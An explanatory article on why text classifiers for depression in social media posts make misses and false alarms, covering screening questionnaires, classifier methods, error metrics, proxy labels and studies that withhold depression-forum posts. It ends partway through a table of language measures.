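# Why text classifiers miss depression in social media posts and raise false alarms

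## What is depression screening from social media text?

Depression screening from social media text is the use of software to estimate, from what people write online, who may have clinical depression. A program called a depression classifier labels a single post or a person's whole posting history "depressed" or "not depressed". A miss (or false negative) is a depressed person, or a post expressing depression, that the classifier labels "not depressed". A false alarm (or false positive) is a person or post that it wrongly labels "depressed". Researchers have built such classifiers for Twitter since 2013, at first from word counts and lately from large language models, but the classifiers still make both kinds of error.

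### Depression and ordinary sadness

NIMH's *Depression*, a fact sheet from the US National Institute of Mental Health, defines clinical depression as several symptoms that last most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks and interfere with daily life. At least one symptom must be low mood or a loss of interest in most activities. The others include fatigue, disturbed sleep, changes in appetite, guilt, poor concentration and thoughts of death. Sadness on its own usually passes. WHO's *Depression*, from the World Health Organization, likewise distinguishes a depressive episode from regular changes of mood.

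Little of this definition concerns sounding sad, and loss of interest can take the place of low mood. NIMH adds that older adults may report a lack of emotion, and that depressed men may seem angry or irritable. Some viruses and thyroid disorders produce the same symptoms, and text cannot replace the physical exam and lab tests that a clinician uses to rule them out.

### Screening and its questionnaires

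Screening is a quick check of many people, most of them healthy, to find the few who need a proper assessment. *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), a statement by the independent US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), recommends it for all adults, including those with no recognised signs of depression. Every positive result should lead to further assessment to confirm or reject the diagnosis.

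The usual screening tool is a short questionnaire that people fill in themselves. Social media studies often use the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), the Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale (CES-D) or the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI).

| Questionnaire | Items | Period covered | Score range | Usual cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | 9 | Past two weeks | 0–27 | 10 |
| CES-D | 20 | Past week | 0–60 | 16 |
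| BDI (original) | 21 | Today | 0–63 | 10 mild, 20 moderate, 30 severe |

The CES-D and BDI figures come from *Table 1. Characteristics of Case-Finding Instruments Used to Detect Depression in Adults*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The PHQ-9's items match the nine criteria for a major depressive episode in the DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, and respondents rate each one from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), as *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* explains. A shorter form, the PHQ-8, omits the question on suicidal thoughts. Newer studies often use the BDI-II, a revision that rewords the BDI's 21 items to fit the diagnostic criteria more closely, according to *Depression Assessment Tools*, a guide from the Medical University of South Carolina (MUSC).

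USPSTF reports that the PHQ-9 questionnaire, at a cutoff of 10, correctly identified 85% of people with major depression and 85% of people without it when checked against a clinical interview. The scores of the two groups overlap. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants. The median score was 13 among people with major depression and 3 among the rest, but about a quarter of the depressed participants scored 9 or lower, below the usual cutoff. A classifier that reproduced PHQ-9 results perfectly would therefore still misclassify some people.

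### One post or a whole history

"Detecting depression" covers two tasks. In the post-level task, the classifier predicts whether a single post expresses depression. In the user-level task, it uses everything a person has posted over months or years to predict whether that person is depressed. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 studies and found that 47 classified people directly. Another 25 classified single or pooled posts and then inferred the account owner's mental health status.

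A single flagged post is weak evidence that the person who wrote it is depressed. In one Twitter sample from 2013, users averaged about 4,500 posts a year. At that rate, a classifier with an excellent false-alarm rate of 1% on harmless posts would still flag about 45 posts a year from a healthy user. A rule that one flagged post makes a person depressed would therefore label nearly everyone depressed. One post also cannot establish that symptoms have lasted two weeks. *Online Expressions, Offline Struggles* (2025) found sadness and pessimism among control users too, the comparison group that researchers presume is not depressed. Crying, self-dislike, suicidal thoughts and changes in sleep were more common among the depressed users.

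A model that classifies people well from their whole post histories may still fail to locate the posts that matter because, as *PAT* (2026) notes, a label attached to a person gives the model little specific information about any one post. Datasets also label posts differently. *Social Media as a Measurement Tool of Depression in Populations* (De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz, 2013) counted every post that a depressed user wrote in the three months after onset as "depression-indicative", including one that opens "Having a job again makes me happy". For *Detection of depression on social networks using transformers and ensembles* (2023), two specialists labelled Reddit posts by their text and put posts that offer help to depressed people in the "not depressed" class. A classifier trained on the first dataset would therefore learn something different from one trained on the second, even if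 their scores were the same.

### What the classifiers work on

Take an invented post of 13 words: "Can't sleep again. I cancelled on my friends and I don't even care."

The oldest method counts pieces of text. An n-gram is a run of *n* neighbouring words or characters, so "sleep" is a one-word n-gram and "can't sleep" a two-word one. Character n-grams tolerate odd spelling: "sleep" breaks into "sle", "lee" and "eep", and all three also occur in "sleeeep". Because common words would swamp the rest, researchers usually weight the counts by TF-IDF, term frequency times inverse document frequency:

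tf-idf(*t*, *d*) = tf(*t*, *d*) × ln(*N* / df(*t*))

Here tf(*t*, *d*) is the number of times term *t* occurs in post *d*, *N* is the number of posts in the collection, and df(*t*) is the number of posts that contain the term. If "I" occurs in 6,000 posts of a 10,000-post collection, "sleep" in 200 and "can't sleep" in 40, the invented post scores 2 × ln(10,000/6,000) = 1.02 for "I", 3.91 for "sleep" and 5.52 for "can't sleep". A simple model such as logistic regression multiplies each score by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds the products to a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, a constant of −2 and zero for every other term, the sum is 0.38 and the probability is 0.59, so a model with a cutoff of 0.5 classifies the post as depressed.

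The weakness is that a term has the same weight whatever it means in a post. *Semi-Supervised Approach to Monitoring Clinical Depressive Symptoms in Social Media* (2017) gives the example of "depression", which may refer to an economic slump or a tropical storm. A classifier may also rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without reflecting the illness. The word "therapist" could be such a feature.

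LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a dictionary program that sorts words into categories, such as sadness, negation or first-person pronouns, and reports each category's share of a text. In the invented post, "I", "my" and "I" make up 3 of 13 words, or 23%, and the two negations make up 15%. The post contains no word for sadness. If the dictionary lists "care" under positive emotion, the post's bleakest phrase raises its positive-emotion score. These shares are more informative over a long posting history than over 13 words. In *Predicting Depression via Social Media* (2013), De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues found that first-person pronouns were 68% more frequent among depressed Twitter users, averaged over a year of posts.

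Encoders such as BERT, a language model from 2018, take word order and context into account. BERT splits a post into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. Each layer then uses a mechanism called self-attention to adjust these lists based on the surrounding tokens, so "care" gets different numbers in "don't even care" than in "take care". BERT's makers first trained it on large amounts of general text. Fine-tuning continues that training on labelled posts, with a small added output layer that returns a probability. The original BERT takes at most 512 tokens at once, far less than a year of posting, so user-level systems need a way to combine posts. *Depression detection in social media posts using affective and social norm features* (2023) stacks two levels, one for the posts and one for the user. *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection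 of Depression* (2022) first uses psychiatric questionnaires to pick out risky posts, because feeding in every post may harm accuracy.

Large language models need no training on labelled posts. The researcher writes an instruction, called a prompt, which might ask whether the post shows signs of depression and which symptoms it contains, and the model generates a reply. For the invented post, a plausible reply would list poor sleep, withdrawal from friends and loss of interest. A prompt that includes a few solved examples is called "few-shot", and one with none is called "zero-shot". The wording matters because a yes-or-no format forces the model to answer even when the post doesn't contain enough information. The invented post is enough to answer yes to "Does this post show signs of depression?", but no single post is enough to answer "Is the writer depressed?"

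### Counting the errors

Researchers summarise both kinds of error with a handful of measures. Imagine 100 people, 20 of them depressed, and a classifier with these results:

| | Labelled "depressed" | Labelled "not depressed" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 14 | 6 (misses) | 20 |
| Not depressed | 8 (false alarms) | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Recall, which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of depressed people that the classifier flags, here 14/20, or 0.70. Specificity is the share of non-depressed people that it does not flag, here 72/80, or 0.90. Precision, which clinicians call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are depressed, here 14/22, or 0.64. Precision falls when depression is rarer in the group.

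F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here. It does not count the 72 correct negatives. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 86%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that labelled everybody "not depressed" would reach 80% without identifying anyone with depression.

All of these depend on the cutoff, but AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen depressed person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-depressed one. The 100 people form 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one depressed and one non-depressed person, and if the depressed person scores higher in 1,360 of them, the AUC is 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A system with a high AUC can still have a badly placed cutoff, so AUC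 does not show how many depressed people the system would miss in use.

For comparison, a PHQ-9 with the 85% figures above would find 17 of the 20 depressed people and raise 12 false alarms among the other 80.

### From Twitter in 2013 to the language models of 2026

The idea of screening social media text for depression predates the classifiers. *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* (Owen, 2024) traces it to psychiatrists who read a Norwegian web forum in 1999 and to a 2009–2010 study that screened students whose Facebook updates mentioned symptoms.

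Two Twitter studies from 2013 set the pattern for automatic detection. In the one that classified users, De Choudhury and colleagues paid online workers to complete the CES-D and asked for their Twitter names. They also used the BDI to weed out careless answers. Of the 476 users in the final group, 171 scored as depressed at a cutoff of 22, which the researchers preferred because the usual cutoff of 16 yields many false positives. Their best model used posting times, contacts, LIWC categories and a list of depression-related words. It reached a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.63, so it missed more than a third of the depressed users. Its accuracy was about 72%, compared with 64% for labelling everyone "not depressed".

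The companion post-level study reported a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.68, but its test was easier because it compared 117 people with severe scores against 157 with very low scores and left out everyone in between. The researchers also split the posts at random, so posts by one person could appear in both the training and the test data, and features such as follower counts may have helped the model recognise the author.

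Questionnaires were too slow for the large datasets that followed. Owen notes that by 2017 a Reddit collection held 9,210 users who had stated a diagnosis of depression, along with 107,274 controls. Such statements are proxy labels, which use online behaviour in place of a clinical assessment. *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* describes a 2016 classifier that used TF-IDF with logistic regression, and a 2017 neural network that processed each post and then combined the results for the user. Fine-tuned transformers such as BERT followed around 2020, and prompted models a few years later.

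Recent work tends to assess symptoms and severity as well as whether someone has depression. At eRisk, a yearly competition in which teams test systems on the same data, the 2025 tasks included ranking sentences by their relevance to each of the 21 BDI symptoms and detecting depression early from full conversations, according to *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025). In the 2026 competition, language models interviewed 20 simulated personas and estimated their BDI-II scores; the system in *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) averaged 11.5 messages per conversation. Success with simulated personas is weak evidence about patients. Other studies still use social media posts. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) compares fine-tuned baselines with nine language models small enough to run on local hardware, and presents its system as a tool for triage rather than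 clinical assessment. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Mental Health*, reviewed 92 studies and found few that evaluated such models in real healthcare settings.

Classifiers tend to make errors on particular groups of people. Puspo, Bucur and colleagues warn in *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (2026) that social media data may reflect only people who are willing to discuss their mental health openly. If so, depressed people who never mention their illness, some because they are ashamed of it, are scarce in the training data and easy to miss. False alarms tend to involve people who discuss depression without having it, such as a relative asking for advice, and people who write unhappily without being ill. When De Choudhury and colleagues applied their post-level model to 20 American cities in 2013, it appeared to overestimate depression in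 more cities than it underestimated, and they suspected that it was misclassifying some of Twitter's general negativity as illness.

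## How do researchers decide who counts as depressed?

Most researchers rely on proxy labels drawn from online behaviour, and few assess the people whose posts they collect. *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* (Bucur, Moldovan and colleagues, 2025) lists 59 English-language datasets published between 2019 and 2024. The labels came from users' own statements that they had a diagnosis in 20 of them, from people who read and judged the posts in 18, and from questionnaires or medical records in only six.

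How researchers choose the "depressed" group matters because a classifier can learn to detect some other difference between that group and the controls instead of depression. If the test data are labeled the same way, the classifier can still score well by relying on that difference.

### Four proxies and the errors they build in

The most common proxy for depression is a stated diagnosis. Researchers search millions of posts for a phrase such as "I was diagnosed with depression", often check by hand that the statement looks sincere, and then download the rest of each matching user's posts. *A Psychologically Informed Part-of-Speech Analysis of Depression in Social Media* (Bucur, Podină and Dinu, 2021) reports that in the data for the 2018 eRisk competition, a stated diagnosis counted but "I have depression" and "I am depressed" did not. A user who wrote "I am depressed" every week without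 mentioning a diagnosis could therefore end up among the controls.

Some researchers count people as depressed if they say on social media that they have been diagnosed. Many of these people also write about therapists, medication and symptoms, so those words predict the label. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* points out that someone who announces a diagnosis on Twitter is not trying to conceal it, and is probably not one of the undiagnosed people whom screening should find.

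Using posts in a support forum as a proxy for depression takes less work, because researchers need not search for any phrase. They label every post in r/depression, a Reddit topic forum (or subreddit), as "depressed". Researchers still do this. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) used forum labels for 262,276 Reddit entries, though they warned that people can post in such a forum without meeting the criteria for the illness. For example, a mother who asks r/depression how to help her son is labeled depressed. Because the classifier learns the forum's vocabulary, it may well raise a false alarm when she posts her next question elsewhere.

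A third proxy is following a mental health account on a platform such as Twitter. It is the least selective, because charities, clinicians and relatives, as well as patients, follow these accounts. Their posts often contain the language of awareness campaigns, which bears little resemblance to how an ill person writes.

To check stated diagnoses, clinicians read each statement along with some of the surrounding posts and discard those that seem false or doubtful. This removes jokes and exaggerations, but it cannot add depressed users who never stated a diagnosis, and the clinicians still see only what users chose to post. Experts may also favour explicit evidence. For *CNSocialDepress* (2025), a Chinese dataset, four researchers with expertise in psychology annotated posts by 116 users of the platform Weibo who had disclosed a diagnosis and 117 who had not. Their primary criteria included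 clinical symptoms, medical records and explicit self-reports. A classifier trained on such annotations is likely to rely on the same evidence and may easily miss a person who mentions none of it.

### Control users who never mention mental health

Choosing the comparison group is at least as hard. Researchers have no clinical information about potential healthy controls either, so the obvious precaution is to exclude anyone who talks about mental health. *Context is Important in Depressive Language* (2024) describes how SMHD, a Reddit dataset from 2018, left out candidates who had posted in a mental health forum or used mental health terms.

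That precaution creates shortcuts. Suppose that 30% of depressed people and 6% of everyone else write the word "therapist" at some point (the figures are invented). Among 10,000 people, 1,000 of them depressed, 300 depressed people and 540 others would use the word, so only about 36% of those who use it would be depressed.

Suppose a researcher builds a balanced dataset of 1,000 depressed users and 1,000 controls. If the controls are a random sample of people without depression, about 60 of them will have used the word "therapist", so the word is useful but fallible evidence of depression. If the researcher instead excludes from the controls everyone who has mentioned mental health, none of them will have used it. Every user in the dataset who writes "therapist" is then depressed, so the classifier can treat the word as proof. Among the original 10,000 people, a classifier that relied on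 the word alone would raise 540 false alarms and miss the 700 depressed people who never wrote it. Its test score would reflect none of those false alarms, because the researcher used the same rule to choose the controls in the test data.

SMHD and a similar dataset called RSDD exclude mental health posts from the diagnosed users' histories too, which removes the most obvious of these words.

The controls may not be healthy either. *Exploring Profiles of Cognitive Distortions Associated with Mental Health Disorders* (2026) acknowledges assuming that users have no mental health problem if they never reported one or visited a mental health forum. A depressed person who hides the illness would therefore be counted as a healthy control, and the classifier would learn from that person's posts to mistake concealed depression for health.

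A looser rule for choosing controls has different drawbacks. The eRisk 2018 data had 214 depressed users and 1,493 controls. The controls were random users with no stated diagnosis, and they could include people active in r/depression. This keeps some ordinary talk about depression in the control group, but it also lets in depressed people who had never stated a diagnosis in the required form. The two groups still wrote about different subjects, and most of the controls seem to have used Reddit to discuss things other than depression. The nouns most typical of the depressed group included "therapist", "anxiety" and "boyfriend", while those of the controls included "government", "president" and "trump".

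### When each class comes from a different forum

The problem is easiest to see where forum membership determines both labels. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (Hasan and Saquer, 2026) brings together four datasets as a proposed common standard for the field. None is about depression alone, but one has a depression class among its seven equal classes, which total 105,000 posts. Six classes come from forums for ADHD, anxiety, bipolar disorder, depression, complex post-traumatic stress disorder and schizophrenia, and the control class comes from r/Politics, r/BicycleTouring, r/Confidence and r/Sports.

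Hasan and Saquer mixed several control forums so that a classifier would pick up the language of mental illness instead of forum topics. This seems unlikely to work, because the control forums probably contain little discussion of depression, so a classifier can still separate the groups by that topic. Mixing the controls only prevents it from using one particular hobby, such as cycling, as the sign of health.

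In another of the four datasets, which pools several disorders and compares them with similar control forums, the posts differ in more than the writer's health. About 26% of control posts contained a link, against 3% of mental health posts. Mental health posts averaged 36 pronouns, against 12 in control posts. Some of that difference may reflect illness, since depressed people use "I" more often. But anyone describing a personal problem uses more pronouns than someone sharing a news story, so a healthy person's request for advice about a divorce would look more like the mental health posts.

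The researchers also removed users who had posted in both kinds of forum, to avoid contaminating the classes, but those users would be the most instructive. For example, a depressed cyclist who posts in r/depression and r/BicycleTouring could teach a classifier that people who write about bicycles can also be depressed.

Human checks on the labels can show near-perfect agreement on whether a post mentions mental illness without establishing whether its author is ill. Two annotators reviewed 1,000 posts from the pooled dataset, and their agreement exceeded 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Their instructions were to mark a post as "mental disorder" if it explicitly mentioned mental illness, emotional disturbance or a diagnosis, and as "control" if it dealt with unrelated subjects such as hobbies or politics.

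RoBERTa, a refinement of the language model BERT, scored correspondingly high on the pooled dataset, with an F1 of up to 0.995 on held-out posts from the training forums and 0.96 on posts from forums outside its training data. The second figure is weak evidence that the model generalises, because the new test again compared personal distress with impersonal subjects. On one side were r/BPD (for borderline personality disorder), r/SocialAnxiety and r/offmychest, and on the other were r/travel and r/geopolitics. Posts in r/offmychest, where people unburden themselves about all sorts of things, counted as signs of a mental disorder.

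Hasan and Saquer also measured how much the vocabularies of the seven classes differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate). The disorder classes differed from the controls by about 0.41 on average, but from one another by only 0.18 to 0.23. Depression and bipolar disorder were the most alike. Telling depressed people apart from people with a different illness, or from healthy people who are upset, is therefore harder than telling them apart from the controls.

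Researchers can take their non-depressed examples from a forum that covers similar subjects. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* used posts from r/AdviceForTeens, where sadness and trouble with friends are common subjects, and removed the names of both forums from the text. This makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by spotting emotional language. The labels are still guesses, because a depressed teenager who asks for advice counts as "not depressed", and someone who posts in r/depression out of worry for a friend counts as "depressed". In *Identifying Depression on Reddit*, Pirina and Çöltekin (2018) experimented with different training data and warned that a poor choice of texts can lead to misleading conclusions.

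### A test on clinically assessed people

The most direct test of proxy labels concerns schizophrenia, not depression. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019), Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues trained classifiers on three proxies, then tested them on people whom clinicians had diagnosed.

They built four datasets:

- **Affiliation.** 861 Twitter users who followed the account of a support organisation for people with schizophrenia and their caregivers, with 539 controls.
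- **Self-report.** 412 Twitter users who had stated that they had a schizophrenia diagnosis, with 345 controls.
- **Appraised self-report.** 153 Twitter users, with 107 controls. Two psychiatrists began with 635 people who had stated a diagnosis and read each statement with the ten posts before and after it. They kept only the statements that they judged genuine.
- **Patients.** 88 people with a clinical diagnosis and 55 healthy volunteers whom clinicians had screened for psychiatric disorders. All of them agreed to share their Facebook or Twitter archives.

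For the three proxy datasets, the controls came from a random sample of Twitter users. The researchers dropped anyone who had mentioned schizophrenia, then matched the rest to the target group on language and on numbers of posts, followers and accounts followed. Every classifier started from the same 550 features: the 500 most frequent runs of one to three words, weighted by TF-IDF, and 50 LIWC measures. The researchers first scored each classifier by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of a dataset and tests it on the rest. They then tested all four classifiers on the same 20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers, whom they had kept out of training.

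| Training labels | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on assessed people | Patients missed (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 18 | 5 |
| Self-report | 0.80 | 0.38 | 8 | 7 |
| Appraised self-report | 0.85 | 0.51 | 5 | 8 |
| Patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 6 | 1 |

The model that performed best on its own data did worst on patients. Its AUC was 0.20, well below the 0.50 expected from guessing, so it tended to rank healthy people above patients. The model trained on appraised self-reports identified 15 of the 20 patients, but it flagged nearly everybody. Its accuracy was 55%, lower than the 69% it would have scored by labelling all 29 people as ill.

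The learned weights help to explain the reversal. In the affiliation model, "mental health", "help" and "illness" counted strongly towards schizophrenia, while "I'm" and several swear words counted against it. That pattern would fit a group that included charities and professionals. The actual patients rarely used the vocabulary of mental health support, and "I'm" counted slightly towards illness in the model trained on them. A classifier trained to identify campaigners will therefore tend to rank patients lowest.

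Individual errors followed the same pattern. One healthy volunteer joked about using a phone in day mode "because I am mentally ill", and the affiliation model treated the joke as evidence of schizophrenia. Another used "creepy", "hell", "jesus" and "help" in casual conversation and remarks about pop culture. The appraised self-report model flagged this volunteer because it had learned those words from people describing their illness. The affiliation model missed a patient who swore often, because it treated swearing as a sign of health. The appraised self-report model missed another patient, who wrote mostly about travel and hobbies, because it found no disclosure, symptoms or account of personal struggles in the posts.

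The travel enthusiast is the hardest case for the whole approach because their posts contain no evidence of depression. Better labels would correct the classifier's weight on "mental health", but they wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

Data from 29 people provide little evidence about which proxy is best. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.74 around the AUC of 0.51, which includes the self-report model's 0.38. The difference between the affiliation model and the patient-trained model is much more certain, because their intervals, about 0.01 to 0.39 and 0.67 to 0.97, don't overlap.

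Some of the drop in performance may reflect a change of website rather than a bad label, because all the proxy data came from Twitter, while 99% of the posts in the patient study came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues checked for this by comparing numerical summaries of the words used on the two sites. They found similarities of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy volunteers, where 1 is the maximum. That check is less reassuring because the language of the self-report group also had a similarity of 0.98 to that of the patients, and the classifier trained on that group still failed.

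The patient-trained model also had the advantage of learning from people recruited in the same way as those in the test. It may have picked out patients partly by wording typical of Facebook, since about 83% of the patients supplied Facebook data, compared with 58% of the healthy volunteers. The proxy models clearly failed on the test group, but the gap between them and the patient-trained model probably overstates how much clinical labels alone would help.

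Depression is also much more common than schizophrenia and has different symptoms, so none of these figures applies to it directly. But the same mechanism could easily apply, because labels based on public talk about any illness select people who talk about it.

### Who discloses, and for how long the label holds

A classifier can score well even when the labels it learns from are flawed. *Contextual Gaps in Machine Learning for Mental Illness Prediction* (2023) combined a machine-learning experiment with a qualitative study of diagnostic disclosures. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.91, but the qualitative study found major conceptual errors. The disclosures represented a narrow range of experiences of diagnosis, which led to paradoxes in the trained model. The F1 score could not have revealed these errors because it measures agreement with the flawed labels.

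Depression also comes and goes, but a user's label in a dataset usually doesn't change. In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) revisited a widely used Twitter dataset whose depressed users had disclosed a diagnosis more than five years earlier. From each of three periods, an annotator read up to 30 posts per user, selecting those that had most raised a classifier's estimate that the user was depressed. The annotator looked for evidence of depression using the clinical criteria and knowledge of how people write about mental illness.

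In 2012–2015, around the time of the disclosures, 76% of the depressed group showed at least some evidence of depression. The share fell to about 45% in 2015–2018 and 39% in 2018–2021. These figures are rough, because agreement with two other annotators was only fair to moderate and there could have been stronger evidence outside the 30 posts. Still, anyone who trained a classifier on these users' recent posts with the old label would probably include many people who no longer seemed depressed, and perhaps no longer were.

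Knowing when each person was diagnosed would help, but dates are hard to recover from posts. The automated method in *Linguistic trajectories of bipolar disorder on social media* (2025) inferred the time of diagnosis correctly in 75% of cases.

The same annotation also covered controls, which is rare. They had been drawn at random from Twitter and matched to the depressed group on age and gender. In the first period, 3 of the 83 controls whose posts the annotator read (about 4%) showed strong evidence of depression, and 15 showed at least some. If 4% of the eRisk 2018 controls were depressed too, that would be about 60 people, compared with 214 in the depressed group.

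Harrigian and Dredze trained and tested a simple model within each period, after filtering out posts with mental health keywords. Its AUC was 0.71 in the first period, 0.66 in the second and 0.68 in the third. Performance barely changed even though the visible signs of depression appeared to have roughly halved. The annotation may have missed signs that the model could use. Harrigian and Dredze were more worried that the model might be recognising lasting traits of the kind of person who discloses a diagnosis.

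Irritable or depressed mood was the most common evidence of depression in the depressed group, and the irritation often took the form of arguments with other users. Many members of the group also overshared, writing about sex, family conflict and drug use in ways that most people avoid in public. Fan accounts for celebrities such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato were unusually common in the group, apparently because fans had been discussing the mental health of young stars. Daily horoscopes were unusually common among the controls, though there was no clinical reason for this.

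Some of these traits are linked to depression. People with the illness tend to score higher on neuroticism, a lasting disposition to negative emotion, and some use social media to cope. But a classifier is likely to raise a false alarm about a quarrelsome, indiscreet Twitter user who is well, and to miss a reserved person who is severely depressed.

### Why researchers keep using proxies

The main argument for proxies is scale. According to the overview by Bucur and colleagues, searching for stated diagnoses can produce datasets with hundreds of thousands of users, while few people agree to fill in a questionnaire and hand over their posts. Ernala and colleagues had only 88 patients. Small samples bring their own errors, as shown by the wide intervals around those AUCs. Modern language models also benefit from large amounts of text about mental health, such as the text used to adapt BERT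 into MentalBERT.

Proxies such as forum labels also cost almost nothing to collect, whereas a patient study needs clinicians, recruitment, consent and a plan for participants who appear to be in danger. Boulila and colleagues consider clinical labels generally impractical at the scale of their dataset because of privacy, consent and limits on access to data.

Privacy concerns count both for and against using public posts. Researchers who use them don't have to approach vulnerable people or hold their medical records. But while the patients in the 2019 study agreed to take part, the Twitter users it treated as proxy cases had only posted in public. Harrigian and Dredze note that many people who disclose a mental illness online worry about losing work, damaging relationships or attracting abuse.

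Stated diagnoses do have some value. Three-quarters of the depressed group in *Then and Now* showed some evidence of the illness around the time of disclosure, compared with 18% of the controls. That is good enough for studying how people who disclose depression write about it, but a much weaker basis for finding people who don't disclose it. Collecting more data of the same kind will not help, because if the controls are chosen by the same rule, the word "therapist" will still look like proof of depression.

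*Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) suggests, as a compromise, checking the proxy against an established clinical measure in at least a subsample. A team with 100,000 proxy-labelled users might persuade only a few hundred to complete a PHQ-9. The team could still use those responses to estimate how many of the "depressed" users currently have symptoms and, if the sample included controls, how many of the "healthy" ones do too.

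## What happens when posts about depression are removed?

Classifiers get worse, but they still do much better than guessing. In the main experiment, on Reddit users, F1 fell from 0.729 to 0.681 when researchers withheld everything posted in depression forums and retrained the classifier, and to 0.648 when they didn't retrain it. Other researchers have deleted single words or whole sentences instead, which lowered F1 by 0.006 to 0.057.

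Choosing users by forum membership or stated diagnosis selects people who talk about depression. Removing their posts about depression shows how much a classifier relied on those posts. It is also the easiest way to simulate people who keep quiet about their illness, for instance out of shame (self-stigma).

### Withholding 17 forums

*Detecting Linguistic Traces of Depression in Topic-Restricted Text* (Wolohan, Hiraga and colleagues, 2018) reports the main experiment. The researchers counted users as depressed if they had started a thread in r/depression, and began with the 10,000 most recent authors there. The controls had started a thread in r/AskReddit, a general forum with more than 18 million subscribers. Its question-and-answer format resembles the requests for advice in r/depression, and many of the depressed users also posted there.

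The researchers downloaded each person's whole available history and kept only people who had written more than 1,000 words. That left 12,106 users, 4,947 of them labelled depressed, and about 149 million words. To check the labels, two of the researchers read 150 posts from the front page of r/depression and agreed that 147 showed at least self-diagnosed symptoms. They didn't check the controls, but expected up to 1 in 20 of them, or about 360 people, to be depressed.

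For the second version of the data, they withheld all posts and comments in 17 forums. They found these by following links from r/depression to forums such as r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth, and from there to related ones. They also added forums with depression-related names from among those that depressed users visited often. This version had 4,324 depressed users and 7,153 controls.

The classifiers were linear support vector machines. Like logistic regression, they give each feature a weight and add up the results, but they choose the weights that leave the widest possible margin between the two groups. The best classifier combined LIWC measures with single words, word pairs and runs of two to four characters.

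| Posts used for training | Posts used for testing | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.818 | 0.786 | 0.729 |
| Depression forums withheld | Depression forums withheld | 0.787 | 0.752 | 0.681 |
| All | Depression forums withheld | 0.780 | 0.732 | 0.648 |

The bottom row is closest to ordinary use, where a developer trains a classifier on people who talk openly about depression and then runs it on people who may not. F1 fell by 8.1 points in that case, and retraining on the restricted posts recovered 3.3 of them. Simpler models also scored lower. One that used only LIWC measures fell from 0.680 to 0.613, even after retraining.

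The drop in accuracy understates how much performance fell, because the restricted data contains a smaller share of depressed users. Labelling everyone "not depressed" would be right 59% of the time in the full data and 62% in the restricted data. The best model's lead over that rule therefore shrank from about 23 percentage points to 16.

Wolohan and colleagues don't report misses and false alarms separately, but anyone can work them out from accuracy and F1. The share of all users whom a model correctly flags is

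*t* = (1 − accuracy) × F1 / (2 × (1 − F1))

For the retrained model, this gives 0.213 × 0.681 / (2 × 0.319) = 0.227, or 227 people correctly flagged in every 1,000. The model trained on all posts correctly flagged about 203 in the same restricted data. Retraining therefore found about 25 more depressed people per 1,000 users, but it also raised about 18 more false alarms. If the test data had the same mix of depressed users and controls as the whole restricted dataset, the retrained model missed about 40% of the depressed users and wrongly flagged 10% of the controls, while the model trained on all posts missed 46% of the depressed users.

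The AUCs almost exactly match the average of recall and specificity, so they seem to come from the final yes-or-no labels rather than from a ranking of users by score. They are not directly comparable with AUCs that measure ranking. The researchers still considered the overall performance respectable, partly because published figures for primary-care doctors are no better.

### Less sadness, but still a lot of "I"

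The same study compared the two groups' language before and after the deletion. The table gives the midpoints of the published 95% intervals. The first five measures are percentages of all words, and the last three are LIWC's summary scores, from 0 to 100. A high "analytic" score indicates formal, logical writing, "authentic" indicates personal and self-disclosing writing, and "clout" indicates the confident tone of someone with high status.

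| LIWC measure | Controls | Depressed, all posts | Depressed, forums withheld | Share of the gap that closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 4.9 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 31% |
| Sadness | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 55% |
| Negative emotion | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 40% |
| Anxiety | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 32% |
| Focus on the present | 11.7 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 42% |
| Analytic | 46.9 | 34.5 | 38.4 | 30% |
| Authentic | 44.6 | 57.0 | 51.9 | 40% |
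| Clout | 53.1 | 45.3 | 46.4 | 14% |

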